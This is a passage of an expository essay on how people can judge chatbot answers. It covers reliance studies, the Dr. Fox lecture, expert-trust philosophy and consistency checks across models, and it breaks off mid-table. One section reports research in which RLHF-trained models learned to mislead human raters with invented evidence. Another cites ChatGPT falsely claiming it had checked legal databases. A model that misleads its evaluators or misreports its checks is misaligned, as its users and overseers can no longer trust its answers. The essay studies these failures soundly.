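Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested people on questions that mislead many readers even without a chatbot. They took the questions from two children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a trial group answered correctly. They then gave 308 people eight questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

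| Theta's response | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with incorrect answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

When Theta's answers came without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, so their agreement was slight evidence that Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, and it would not hold for questions in general, but it shows that a likelihood ratio below 1 can occur in practice. A reader with a common misconception will find an error that matches it more plausible than the truth.

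Explanations again raised agreement more for correct answers (11 points) than for incorrect ones (4.6 points). Sources were the only addition that lowered agreement with incorrect answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3 percent of those whose explanations were consistent. A contradiction is one of the few errors a reader can find without knowing the subject, yet most people accepted the answer even when finding the contradiction took only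 simple arithmetic. The flawed explanation of the Riemann hypothesis has no contradiction as plain as the one about Brazil.

### Students who have taken the course

People who know the subject can do far better. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student judged two correct and two wrong solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to introductory problems in those subjects.

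Together the students accepted 60 of the 76 correct solutions they saw (78.9 percent) and 6 of the 76 wrong ones (7.9 percent), so they were ten times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. If 70 percent of solutions are correct to begin with, such a student's approval raises the probability that a solution is correct to about 96 percent.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions. In one sentence of their results, they also write that the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but their figures show that the students more often rejected correct solutions than accepted wrong ones. The students may have done so because the survey had already asked them how confident they were at spotting AI errors, a warning that someone using a chatbot for homework doesn't get.

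With only four problems, a different selection could change the ratio of 10 considerably. The direction of the result is still believable, because these students could work out the answer themselves and compare it with GPT-5.1's. In the exam experiment, too, participants who reported knowing the solution and saw only R1's answer judged it correctly 80 percent of the time. They approved answers because they had checked them independently, not because the text was well written.

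Students who used AI tools more often were somewhat worse at judging the solutions. The correlation was moderate (−0.36) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = .025). This does not show that using AI weakens judgement, because students who find the subject hard may also use AI more.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory as applied to the education of doctors. According to an account from the University of Toronto, they chose someone who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, called him Dr. Myron L. Fox, and wrote him a paper on the subject. They suspected that an impressive enough lecture could leave an experienced audience satisfied that it had learned something, even if the content was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless.

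The audience consisted of psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference. According to the statistics magazine Significance, they asked many questions, were happy with the replies, rated the lecture highly and suspected nothing. But the researchers had no sound lecture for comparison. They measured something like an acceptance rate for empty content, and a likelihood ratio can't be calculated without the rate for good content.

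A 1975 follow-up compared lectures that differed in how much they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was. According to its abstract, reprinted in the magazine Discover, 207 students watched a lecture, rated it and then took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, they gave higher ratings to lectures with more content, but when it was seductive, their ratings did not depend on the amount of content. Students who saw a seductive lecture also did better on the test.

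Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and obtained the same high ratings. The students enjoyed the lecture but, when asked directly, did not think they had learned anything from it. The high ratings in 1973 may therefore have reflected the audience's enjoyment more than any belief that it had learned something. Similarly, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a high overall rating may mean only that it was pleasant to read.

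### How training for approval can produce convincing errors

The Dr. Fox lecture was a deliberate deception. A chatbot could acquire a similar skill without anybody intending it, because developers commonly use people's ratings of its answers to train it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. People rate a model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
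3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

The developers want correct answers, but the score only predicts what people will approve. Suppose the raters notice when an answer contradicts itself but cannot tell whether a quotation is real. Answers that contradict themselves will get low scores, and training will make them rarer. Answers with an apt quotation will get high scores whether the quotation is real or invented, so training will make both kinds more common. Training for approval therefore favours the truth where raters can check it, and otherwise favours whatever looks true to them.

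Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs. To train the first, the researchers tried two reward models, one that had learned from judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the second when its programs passed two simple tests. People with relevant experience then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

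After training, people approved more answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted many more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
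| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these cases, people's verdicts on all the answers, correct and incorrect, were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. They spent at least as long on the newer answers as on the older ones, so lack of effort does not explain the change.

The answers suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it argued for wrong options more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, so there were fewer of the contradictions that helped some of Theta's readers. An answer can also become more convincing without becoming more fluent. The programs became harder to read after training, so the judges relied on a few tests of their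 own, which the wrong programs often passed.

Later work has made these results harder to interpret. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the reading model had received only the beginning of each passage during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reading model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which saw none of the passage, could not have recognised it, so training could reward little besides persuasiveness.

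They repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but used a newer model and gave both programs the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but shortened its passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the passage. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model. They accept the general claim that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead those people, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

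Wen and colleagues write that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

The experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, in which the model usually has access to the material it is answering about, but it is better evidence about what happens when the judge approving answers cannot check them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

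Even if clear writing was once a sign of understanding, training for approval can make it a less reliable one, because it gives wrong answers the features that readers associate with right ones. The effect should be strongest in subjects that the raters could not check. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that match a known answer or pass thorough tests, which removes the incentive to persuade. But an explanation of the Riemann hypothesis for a general reader has no single known answer to match, so people's preferences are more likely to have shaped its style.

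### How far the results carry over

People without the relevant knowledge could usually tell correct answers from incorrect ones only a little better than chance. When half the answers are correct, the share of right verdicts can be compared directly with the pairwise scores that Steyvers and colleagues report. The exam participants scored 54 to 60 percent, and the readers of ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60 percent. On Theta's misleading questions, the range was 44 to 53 percent. The engineering students scored 86 percent, so knowledge of the subject made a much larger difference than any kind of explanation did.

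Wrong answers were also common in all these studies, making up half of the answers in most of them and 37 to 50 percent in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A strong chatbot answering ordinary questions makes far fewer mistakes, so a reader's approval adds less to the probability that an answer is correct. If 95 percent of answers are correct, the best ratio in the exam experiment, 1.44, raises that probability to about 96.5 percent. Even this small gain assumes that readers stay as alert when errors are rare, which none of these experiments tested.

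None of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Better models may make only errors that are harder to notice, in which case readers would accept a larger share of the wrong answers. Or they may explain themselves in ways that make their mistakes easier to find. The experiments measured neither effect.

Participants also had a different task from the reader of the Riemann explanation. They judged a single right-or-wrong answer, such as an exam option or the truth of one fact. The reader gave one verdict on about fourteen claims, five of them false, and would not be paid for getting it right.

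## Judging the source when you cannot judge the claim

The engineering students judged GPT-5.1's solutions well because they could work out the answers themselves. Someone who can't do that might still be able to judge whether a source is trustworthy, as people try to do when they choose a doctor or lawyer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether non-experts can do this.

### Can only a doctor recognise a doctor?

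In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. A doctor's knowledge concerns health and disease, so an examiner would have to check whether the doctor's claims about illness are true and the treatments are right. Socrates and Critias agree that nobody could do this without knowing medicine. If so, only experts in a field can recognise other experts in it.

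In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert. The layperson may have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for the claim, for instance because the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig doesn't count the layperson's reasons as evidence for the claim itself, because he reserves "evidence" for facts and arguments that help to establish a claim. Under the law of likelihood, however, an expert's word is evidence for a claim if the expert is more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false.

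Hardwig is less hopeful about identifying the experts. A layperson who asks the right questions may expose only a few of the more obvious frauds. Asking other experts for a recommendation means relying on more experts, and if the best experts disagree, the layperson has no rational way to choose between them. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called lay trust at least partly "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took this to suggest that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert, but tried to show that a layperson sometimes can be.

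### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagines a novice who has no opinions of their own to rely on in some field and hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice could consider five things:

1. how well each expert argues and answers the other's points
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. how people who assess experts rate them, including any qualifications they have awarded
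4. whether either expert has an interest or bias that could distort their view
5. how often each has been right before

Suppose one expert answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves several points unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but may infer that the first expert knows more, because that would explain the performance. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, since coaching and practice can also make a speaker quick and smooth.

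A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap gives readers a reason to check who funded a study, though it doesn't show which conclusions were wrong.

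Agreement is harder to interpret. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. The same can be true of experts who only sometimes follow one another. Suppose expert A endorses 90 percent of true claims and 45 percent of false ones, which gives A's endorsement a likelihood ratio of 2. Expert B then endorses 80 percent of whatever A has endorsed, true or false. Together they endorse 72 percent of true claims and 36 percent of false ones, and the ratio is still 2. B's agreement adds evidence only if this condition holds:

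P(B agrees | A endorses the claim and it is true) > P(B agrees | A endorses the claim and it is false)

B can meet it without working in isolation. For example, B might listen to A's reasons, look for objections A missed, and agree only after answering them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but they raise Socrates' problem again, because a novice seems unable to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. He responds that the same claim can be "esoteric" (only experts can assess it) or "exoteric" (novices can assess it too), depending on a person's position, and that this can change with time. For example, in 2000 most people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and they come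 true, a novice can conclude that this person knows something about eclipses, without learning any astronomy.

Before a treatment, only someone with medical knowledge can say whether it is right, but afterwards the patient can see whether it worked, which partly answers Socrates. Many people get better anyway, so one recovery proves little, and the novice has to know whether treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. Success is less likely to be luck when the expert has to pick the right answer from thousands of possible ones, as a doctor does when choosing a medicine. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for others, including the people they have trained.

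### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out reliable experts and that people use them. But he argues that they don't help a novice who is genuinely unsure whom to trust. A criterion can help only if the novice can apply it reliably to the dispute in question, and Levy's main premise is that applying any of Goldman's criteria reliably takes expertise the novice lacks.

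| Evidence | Why Levy thinks it takes expertise to use |
|---|---|
| Skill in argument | Smooth rebuttals show rhetorical skill and familiarity with the issues, and a paid advocate can have both |
| Agreement | It counts only if the experts are independent enough, and only someone who knows the field can judge that |
| Appraisal and qualifications | The novice has to decide which appraisers to trust, and both sides of a lasting dispute have well-qualified supporters |
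| Interests | Each side accuses the other of bias, and it is hard to tell whose incentives do more harm |
| Track record | The two sides disagree about what counts as a success and whether it is relevant |

His argument about agreement is especially strong. Scientists depend on one another all the time, often reasonably. A biologist, for example, may accept evolutionary theory partly on trust and doubt a hypothesis that conflicts with it. But how much dependence is reasonable varies from field to field. To judge critics' claim that a consensus in climate science is "groupthink", an outsider would need to know how climate scientists should rely on each other's work.

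Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges questions outside their own field. We have reason to doubt such experts, and a novice deciding between two specialists knows even less. In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Those who trust universities and scientific journals will trust the people they endorse. Someone who trusts unreliable institutions can check credentials just as carefully and end up believing the wrong people.

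Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Watson was responding to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who hold that people have expert authority only if the public regards them as experts. Goldman, by contrast, distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one.

### How far track records escape the objection

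Levy's objection is weakest for predictions that anyone can check. People can see an eclipse without studying astronomy, and a dishonest astronomer could hardly convince a crowd in Santa Fe that one had happened if it hadn't. Levy accepts that some records are this easy to read, but replies that disputes in such fields rarely last because people have already used the records to settle them.

That reply matters less for chatbots. People who ask one about the zeta function seldom face a lasting dispute between experts. They usually have a single source and a question with a settled answer. Often nobody has compiled that source's record on similar questions, but they can build one by testing it on more questions, which a juror can't do with an expert witness.

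Visible success may still be weaker evidence than it seems. Levy notes that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. He also mentions ChatGPT, since anyone can tell whether it is working as designed or producing obvious nonsense. By that standard, a chatbot that wrote the flawed explanation of the Riemann hypothesis would count as working as designed.

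Even a complete and correctly marked record can mislead people who rely on it too soon. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once, and everyone could see how well the others had predicted earlier tosses. When the scientists also moved their estimates towards those of colleagues with the best records, the community became less accurate than when everyone relied on their own tosses. Some scientists had done well early on by luck, and others adopted their mistakes. The estimates then became so similar that later predictions could hardly show which were best. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting the records.

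The scientists in Huang's simulation gather their own data and influence one another, so the results don't show how well novices use track records. Goldman and Levy didn't test this either, and argue mainly from examples. But luck affects short track records for novices too. A chatbot that answers 70 percent of questions correctly has about a 17 percent chance of getting five out of five right.

### Applying the five to a chatbot

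A chatbot's skill in argument is weak evidence that it knows the subject, because it can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. Goldman's inference works when knowledge best explains an expert's performance. With a chatbot, training to produce convincing text explains the performance just as well. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, but it had no way of consulting those databases.

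Other chatbots may agree with an answer because they learned from similar texts, so their agreement can resemble that of the guru's followers.

The nearest thing a chatbot has to a qualification is its score on a published benchmark, a set of questions with known answers used to compare models. The score is better than a diploma in one respect, because it gives the share of questions the model got right. For questions very like those in the benchmark, it estimates the base rate of correct answers. But while a student who can solve hard problems in number theory can usually also explain what a zero of the zeta function is, a model that scores high on problems with a single numerical answer may still leave out the trivial zeros when it writes for beginners. Levy's objection applies here too, since it takes some expertise to judge whether a benchmark is sound and whether its questions were in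 the model's training data.

The interests that matter are mainly the developer's. Developers want their chatbots to be accurate and enjoyable to use, but these aims can conflict when they train a model on users' approval. Competing developers have similar incentives, so comparing their interests rarely helps anyone choose between chatbots. Goldman noticed a similar difficulty with human experts when a whole field shares a bias. A developer's interests are more informative when a question concerns the developer itself, such as whether its paid service is worth the money. Even then, they are a reason to look for other evidence and do not show that the answer is false.

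A track record is the most useful of the five, provided that it concerns similar questions. Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. This is good evidence that Claude can state the hypothesis correctly, but weaker evidence that every claim in a casual explanation will be right. Lean would have rejected a proof with a faulty step, but there is no such check on what Claude says about the height of the first zero in an ordinary chat.

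Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of language but not of the world. But on Goldman's account, a novice doesn't need to know how an expert reaches correct answers, only that the expert keeps reaching them. A good enough record would therefore be a reason to trust a chatbot even if it has no model of the world. Magnus's examples also date from 2023, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

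His doubts about giving a chatbot a single reliability figure have held up better. The figure would vary with the topic, the question's wording and the model version, which the developer may change without users noticing. When a chatbot stops making a well-known mistake, it may have become more reliable in general, or the developer may have fixed only that mistake.

### Testing a chatbot on a subject you know

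People often advise testing a chatbot on a subject you know well and trusting it on others if its answers are good. Magnus explains why this works with an ordinary source. If an encyclopedia is right about everything you can check, it would be a strange coincidence for it to become unreliable exactly where your knowledge ends.

A chatbot may answer well on a much-discussed topic and badly on a related but obscure one. Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, which philosophers discuss often, and its answers could be quite good. He then asked how inductive risk related to the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", a name that appears in only a handful of papers, and ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. When he asked about the thesis without mentioning inductive risk first, it replied that it had no information. Someone who knew about inductive risk but not the thesis could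 have checked the first answer, found it sound and believed the second.

Both people and chatbots tend to know more about subjects that many people have written about. If you test a chatbot on a popular subject and then ask it about an obscure one, its answers may become unreliable at the same point where you can no longer spot its mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot is right about 95 percent of well-known facts and 60 percent of obscure ones. Someone who tests it on 20 well-known facts will probably find about 19 correct answers. That is a good estimate of its accuracy on well-known facts, but a poor guide to whether it will correctly answer the obscure question they ask next. Testing it on 200 well-known facts would make the estimate more precise, but no more useful for judging that answer.

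People can also make the opposite mistake. A specialist who tests the same chatbot on obscure details of their own field will find many errors, and may then distrust its answers to basic questions in other fields, even though most of those answers are correct.

The form of the question also matters. A person who knows a country's history well might check a chatbot's dates, but an explanation of the Riemann hypothesis also contains definitions, exceptions and claims about consequences. The test depends on the tester's knowledge too. Testers who share a common misconception, as many readers of Theta's answers did, may mark a correct answer wrong and a wrong one correct.

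The inference is safer when the two sets of questions are alike. A biologist who wants to know how far to trust a chatbot's explanation of the Riemann hypothesis could ask the same version of that chatbot for a beginner's explanation of an equally famous idea in biology, then check every claim. If several are false, the biologist has learned that the chatbot can sound sure of itself when it is wrong, which is a reason for caution in any subject. If they are all true, the biologist has some reason to trust the Riemann explanation, but the chatbot could still be worse at number theory than at biology. To find out, the biologist would need number theory questions with known answers from someone who understands the subject.

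## Asking again and asking other models

People who have nobody to supply known answers can still ask the chatbot the same question again, reword it, or try other chatbots. They only need to check whether the answers agree, which takes little or no knowledge of the subject.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. If one answer gives the height of the zeta function's first zero as 14.13 and another gives it as 21.02, at least one is wrong, though the reader still has to find out which. If the answers match, both may be right or both may contain the same mistake.

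### Asking the same model again

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from the likely next words, so the same question can produce different answers. Facts the model has learned well should stay the same each time, while invented details should vary.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) turned this idea into a procedure, which the survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) divides into three steps:

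1. Have the model answer the same question several more times.
2. Test whether the new answers support the original one.
3. Combine the results into a score.

A few extra answers give most of the benefit. When ChatGPT compared the answers, the method's ranking of passages by accuracy correlated with the human ranking at 0.78 when the method used twenty extra answers and at 0.76 when it used four. Someone doing this by hand should start a new conversation each time, because a chatbot may repeat an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation.

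A related measure, semantic entropy, dates from 2023. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer, and then measures how spread out the groups are:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If five of ten answers give 14.13 and five give 21.02, the entropy is 1. If eight give 14.13 and two give 21.02, it is about 0.72. If all ten match, it is 0, even if they are all wrong.

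Tools that group answers by meaning can make mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common tools for comparing answers. One tool gave an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum, to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Another gave 0.29 to pairs that meant the same thing, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." When Hoche and colleagues trained a better comparison program, the average score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.68 to 0.76. This is the same kind of pairwise score that Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5.

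A comparison program can't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The models answered each question 50 times, and some questions were graduate-level science problems with four options. In the table, a model "agreed with itself" if at least 80 percent of its answers to a question were the same. The likelihood ratios follow from Ding's percentages.

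| Model | Majority answer correct | Agreed with itself | Correct when it agreed with itself | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |

Of the three models, GPT-4.1 repeated its answers the most, and its repetition was the weakest evidence that an answer was correct. Ding suggests that training on human feedback may concentrate a model's answers on one option without making that option more likely to be correct, but did not test this. The models date from 2025. Stronger ones would get more of these questions right, but their repetition would not necessarily be better evidence of a correct answer.

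### Rewording and reversing the question

Some mistakes depend on how a question is worded, so asking it again in the same words will not expose them. To catch these, a method called SAC3 rewords the question in ways that keep its meaning and checks whether the answers still match. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) used SAC3 as a comparison.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite claims, one claim at a time, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, and a checker can see this without knowing which claim is true.

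Asking related questions in separate conversations could expose the missing exception in the flawed explanation of the Riemann hypothesis. The reader might ask in one conversation whether the hypothesis implies that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and in another whether the function has zeros at −2 or −4. If the chatbot answers yes both times, it has contradicted itself.

Reversing the question is less likely to expose the wrong height. A chatbot that consistently puts the first zero at 21.02 will say that the zero is above 20 and deny that it is below 20. Both replies are wrong, but they are consistent with each other, as two correct replies would be. Gorbett and colleagues call this pattern a flip.

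In a test of 15 models, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check would miss more if developers trained their models to answer pairs of contradictory statements consistently, because a model can learn to avoid contradictions without learning which statement is true.

### Asking several models

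A different model might make different mistakes, so its agreement could be better evidence. As with Goldman's experts, this depends on how independent the models are.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of questions and all three are right on 51.2 percent. A unanimous answer is then correct about 98.5 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, they always agree but are still wrong 20 percent of the time, so asking the second and third models adds no information.

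The error rate of a majority vote depends on how the models' errors overlap. If three models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4 percent. But if exactly two of the three are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is wrong on 30 percent, which is worse than any single model.

For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the exact relation:

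P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two models' errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are independent. If each model is wrong on 20 percent of questions, both are wrong on 4 percent when ρ is 0, about 10 percent when ρ is 0.39, and 20 percent when ρ is 1.

Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

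Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because if the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake.

The pattern persists in newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the votes did not show which one.

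Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help". That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that out. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of about 75 percent, so someone choosing a model at random would usually have done better by polling all 15.

On some of the hardest questions, the models' errors had an obvious common cause. One question depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Models could be out of date about the status of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way, and asking more models with equally old training data would not help.

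Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The known answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula for k judges converts this into a number of effective votes:

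effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two similar sets of items, the best model beat the panel.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. Equally accurate independent judges would have been right almost every time they all agreed. The models' unanimity was still informative, because it was about 3.9 times as common when the panel's answer was right as when it was wrong. A panel worth only a few independent votes can also do better than any of its members, as 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes did in *SynthAVE* (2026).

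Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

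### When agreement is strong evidence

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work. The last column, calculated from Liu's figures, shows how much more often the models all agreed when the panel's answer was right than when it was wrong.

| Questions | Panel right overall | Right when unanimous | Unanimously wrong, share of all questions | Likelihood ratio |
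|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% | 3 |

The models were unanimous on 85 percent of the MATH-500 problems, so the check gave a result for most of them. Even without the check, the models were right far more often on MATH-500 than on the other two sets, which explains part of the difference in the third column.

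Liu attributes much of the rest to how much wrong answers vary. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and models that make mistakes at different steps usually end up with different numbers. Multiple-choice questions allow fewer wrong answers, so models that are guessing will sometimes agree. Models can also share a tendency that leads them all to the same wrong answer. On some science questions, for example, every model gave a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use, and all were wrong.

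Asking different models was also more useful than asking one model repeatedly. Errors were correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers and 0.47 between models from different families. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among 32 answers from one model was right 43.3 percent of the time. Four models answering once each reached 70.0 percent.

These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones. Kohli and Manrique and colleagues compared their panels with the best single model, while Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated answers from one model. Liu also concedes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability.

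Asking several chatbots for the height of the first zero to two decimal places is a fairly good check, because so many wrong numbers are possible. However, 21.02 is the height of another zero, so it is a more likely mistake than most. Asking whether all the zeros have real part 1/2 is a weaker check, because there are only two possible answers. Popular accounts also often leave out the trivial zeros, so several chatbots could easily leave them out too.

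### Using a model as a judge

A person can also show a chatbot's answer to another model and ask whether it is correct. Researchers often do this because it is much cheaper than hiring experts. But a model that cannot answer a question may also be unable to recognise a correct answer.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and the researchers measured how closely AI judges' verdicts agreed with the experts', on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

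In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer as a guide. Its agreement with experts was 0.86 on questions it could answer correctly and 0.16 on those it couldn't. Giving model judges an answer written by an expert largely solved this problem. Even a small model with an expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

An AI-written answer key is unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models. They found that the scores were too high for models less accurate than the marking model, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and too low for more accurate ones.

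Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tried to build a stricter judge for questions that nobody had answered. They collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had AI models answer them. Their main validator, built on OpenAI's o3, checked each answer in three stages:

1. Does the answer address the question?
2. Are its facts and logic sound?
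3. Is it correct overall?

The model repeated each check, and an answer had to pass every time to continue. Answers to 144 of the questions passed. People were able to check the answers to 91 of these questions, and only 10 of the 91 had correct answers. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist, which the validator had not detected.

The researchers had also tried their validators on difficult exam questions with known answers, where about 13 percent of the models' answers were correct. Their published figures imply these acceptance rates:

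| Validator | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
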